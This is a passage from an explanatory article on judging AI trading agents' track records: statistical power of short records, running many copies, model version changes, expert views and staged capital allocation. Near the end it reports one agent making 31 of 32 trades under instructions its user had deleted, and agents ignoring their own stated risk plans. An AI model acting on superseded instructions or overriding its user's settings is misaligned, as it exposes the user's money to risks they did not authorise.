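The record spans almost six months but contains only 90 days of trading, in two markets. In the first fleet, 16% of accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its money. Each trade cost 2.3%, which would ruin most active traders.

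The second fleet lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. About 78% of its trades were bets on a rising price, so falling markets may account for some of the loss. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for human customers of the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured better traders.

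Barton and colleagues divided the second fleet by strategy, prompt and starting date. No group's profit was clearly above zero, and agents that did well in one period did no better than others in the next. The periods were too short for that comparison to rule out modest skill.

Barton and colleagues analysed 6,400 completed trades, but these are not independent, because trades opened on the same day share that day's market. They found that treating each trade as independent makes the confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, so the 6,400 trades contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones (6,400 ÷ 2.5²). With about 136 trades a day, an average correlation of just 0.04 between trades on the same day is enough to cause this. They therefore treat the day as the unit of evidence.

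A large fleet is much better for studying how agents behave. The typical agent in the second fleet borrowed enough to multiply its position by five, however volatile the market was. In the calmest markets, the exchange forcibly closed 0.7% of positions because of losses, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile. Agents that traded at the highest frequency and followed recent price rises held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of the forced closures.

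Comparisons within the fleet can also give clear answers, because the effect of the shared market cancels out. Barton and colleagues recalculated each trade with an automatic exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 0.39% per trade, with an interval from 0.21% to 0.57%, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable. The comparison is evidence that one exit rule was better than the agents' own decisions, but not that any agent had skill.

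### Running many copies

An operator who can't wait three years might hope to run a thousand copies of an AI trader for one year instead. The average of K copies over Y years has a variance of

variance of the average yearly return = S²/Y + R²/(K × Y)

S is the yearly volatility that all copies share, and R is the volatility from each copy's random choices. Adding copies reduces only the second term, while a longer record reduces both.

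Take a trader with a volatility of 15% a year, of which the model's randomness contributes R = 4.6 percentage points, the figure estimated from repeated runs on past markets. The shared part is S = √(15² − 4.6²), or 14.3 points. The standard error of the average yearly return is then:

| Copies | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 14.4 points | 7.2 points |
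| 1,000 | 14.3 points | 7.1 points |

Running even an unlimited number of copies of an AI trader for a year gives only as much precision as running one copy for about 13 months. Multiple copies are still useful for finding rare technical failures and for measuring the model's randomness, which can't be measured from one run.

Subtracting the market's return makes S smaller, but copies of one model also tend to buy the same assets. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in DX Terminal Pro bought the same coin within an hour. Buying on that scale can push up the price that later copies pay, so the record of one small account may overstate what a thousand would earn.

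Running the copies in different markets helps more if their returns are nearly independent, because extra independent bets shorten the time needed to tell any trader's skill from luck. The investor must then either assume that the trader is equally skilled in each market or test only its average skill across them.

### Which trader a record belongs to

An AI trader's record comes from a combination of model, prompt, data, tools and stored memory. An operator can replace any of these overnight, whereas a human manager changes slowly. The supplier can also change the model without the operator's involvement. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the version a firm has validated may therefore not be the one that is trading.

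Models change far faster than evidence accumulates. Alpha Arena's two seasons started less than five weeks apart, but between them xAI's entry changed from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 and Google's from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led on the first day of Season 1.5. At a measured Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum track record length is 2.7 years. An operator who changes models every six months would use five or six models in that time. For a single model's six-month record to be long enough, its measured Sharpe ratio would have to be 2.3.

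There is a reasonable case for carrying a record over to a new model. Qian and colleagues found that changing the agent's design affected results much more than changing the model. Barton and colleagues came to a similar view, finding that users' settings largely determined how much their agents borrowed and that the agents were much more likely to choose coins that their screens displayed. In a separate test on 416 recorded market situations, three leading models made decisions of nearly equal quality. If the surrounding software produces most of the results, much of the old record should still apply.

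But those situations came from only seven days, too few to rule out differences that would matter over a year. Nof1 found that models with identical instructions differed in how often they traded and how willing they were to bet on falling prices. Apparently trivial changes to the prompt also changed their behaviour. The software influences the record too, so changing it can produce what is effectively a different trader, even if the model stays the same.

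Stored memory can change an AI trader's behavior even when nobody updates anything. One DXAP agent made 31 of its 32 trades under instructions its user had deleted, and it still cited those instructions three weeks later.

An investor can give an old record partial weight. Suppose a change shifts the true yearly ratio up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of d. An old record of Y years is then worth

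equivalent years = 1 ÷ (1/Y + d²)

With d = 0.5, a three-year record of the old version counts as 1.7 years of evidence about the new version, and even an endless record would count as only four years. With d = 1, the three-year record counts as nine months. The investor has to choose d by judgement, but should normally choose a much smaller value for a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt than for a new model.

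Performance after an update doesn't measure d reliably, because the market changes too. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) divided a live stock-picking test into two periods. DeepSeek's excess return rose from 0.64% in the first to 3.2% in the second, which the paper attributes to successive model updates. But market conditions in the second period may have suited DeepSeek's choices better. Running the old version alongside the new one would have helped separate the two explanations.

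Running the versions in parallel quickly shows whether they hold similar positions and take similar risks, but detecting a difference in skill takes much longer. The operator should also keep the records of abandoned versions to avoid survivorship bias.

### Whether to trust them with money

People who run or follow these contests mostly doubt that fully autonomous trading works. In May 2026, Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software and data around them. Nof1 plans to sell software for building trading agents, so it has an interest in this view, but its contests also produced mostly losses.

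Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha has a fund driven by language models, was more optimistic, saying that models tend to improve with each release and that managers can correct some of their biases, much as they would with a human analyst. In the firm's own test, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Predicting estimates is a narrower task than trading, because a share price may already reflect the expected change.

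Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, considered most public tests too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He followed 11 contests, and at least one model made money in every one, which is unremarkable when several models enter. The median model made money in only two. If the median model had an even chance of making money in each contest and the contests were independent, it would do so in two or fewer only 3% of the time.

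Moran also thought that the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, had seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but expected the owners of any successful one to keep quiet about it. Public contests could therefore understate how well the best private systems perform, though they would still be a fair warning about the programs that the public can buy.

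Companies are preparing to sell such programs to private investors. Hygentra offers agents to retail traders and brokers, with controls that let users supervise them. Its paper *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) covers four agents and 2,627 trades over six and a half months. On average, two agents made money per trade, one roughly broke even and one lost slightly. A single agent would need a Sharpe ratio of 2.2 to pass the test for skill with a record of that length.

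The paper's headline figure of +32.7 percentage points is the sum of the percentage returns on each agent's trades, averaged across the four agents, so it isn't the return on an account. If the agents traded equally often, it amounts to about 0.05% per trade.

Chinese brokers and asset managers mostly use language models to gather information, write reports and suggest signals, according to Sina, and leave decisions about trades and position sizes to conventional trading systems and human reviewers. A firm can therefore benefit from a model's research without first proving that the model can trade.

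### Raising capital in stages

An investor who still wants to use an AI trader can start with a small account and add money as evidence accumulates. A few weeks of trading with real money, even a small amount, can expose problems that simulated trading hides, well before the record is long enough to show much about skill. For example, DXAP's simulated accounts filled every order at the current price, paid none of the regular charges for holding perpetual futures, and closed losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

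An investor can adjust the amount given to a trader as evidence of skill changes. Suppose the investor would give $100,000 to a trader known to have a true ratio of 1, but initially sees a 10% chance that this trader is that good and a 90% chance that the trader has no skill. If the measured ratio stays at 1, the chance of skill rises to 15% after one year, 33% after three years and 71% after 6.2 years. An investment proportional to that chance would start at $10,000 and rise to $15,000, $33,000 and $71,000 at those times.

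Trading costs are a reason to start with even less money. If a skilled trader earns 10% a year above Treasury bills and an unskilled one loses 2%, the chance that the trader is skilled must exceed 17% before the expected profit is positive. In this example, reaching that level takes a little over a year. Until then, the investor expects to lose money while learning whether the trader is skilled, and should risk no more than that information is worth.

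A loss limit caps the cost of each stage by stopping the trader after a set fall from the starting amount. It also stops some skilled traders. With a volatility of 10% a year, the chance of reaching the limit within three years is:

| Loss limit | Trader with a true ratio of 1 | Trader with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 77% |
| 10% | 13% | 56% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 25% |

These figures assume normally distributed returns and constant monitoring, with gains and losses measured relative to Treasury bills. A 5% limit would reject more than a third of good traders. With a 20% limit, three quarters of unskilled traders survive three years, so survival alone is a poor reason to add money.

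The exchange or broker should enforce the limit, because a model may not follow its own plan. DXAP agents that stated how far the price could fall before a forced closure still took positions of the same size, and they had more forced closures than agents that didn't state this. Automatic orders also need checking, because a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders during one 48-hour period. Even a working limit can fail when the price jumps past it, so the investor should not borrow against the account or commit money they can't afford to lose.

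Adding capital after good results also puts the most money at risk just after a period that may have been lucky. A trader who gains 20% on $10,000 and then loses 10% on $100,000 has a positive percentage return but has lost the investor $8,000. The investor should therefore judge skill by percentage returns and set each new loss limit in dollars. A larger account may also get worse prices, so the investor should check early results at each new size separately before adding more.
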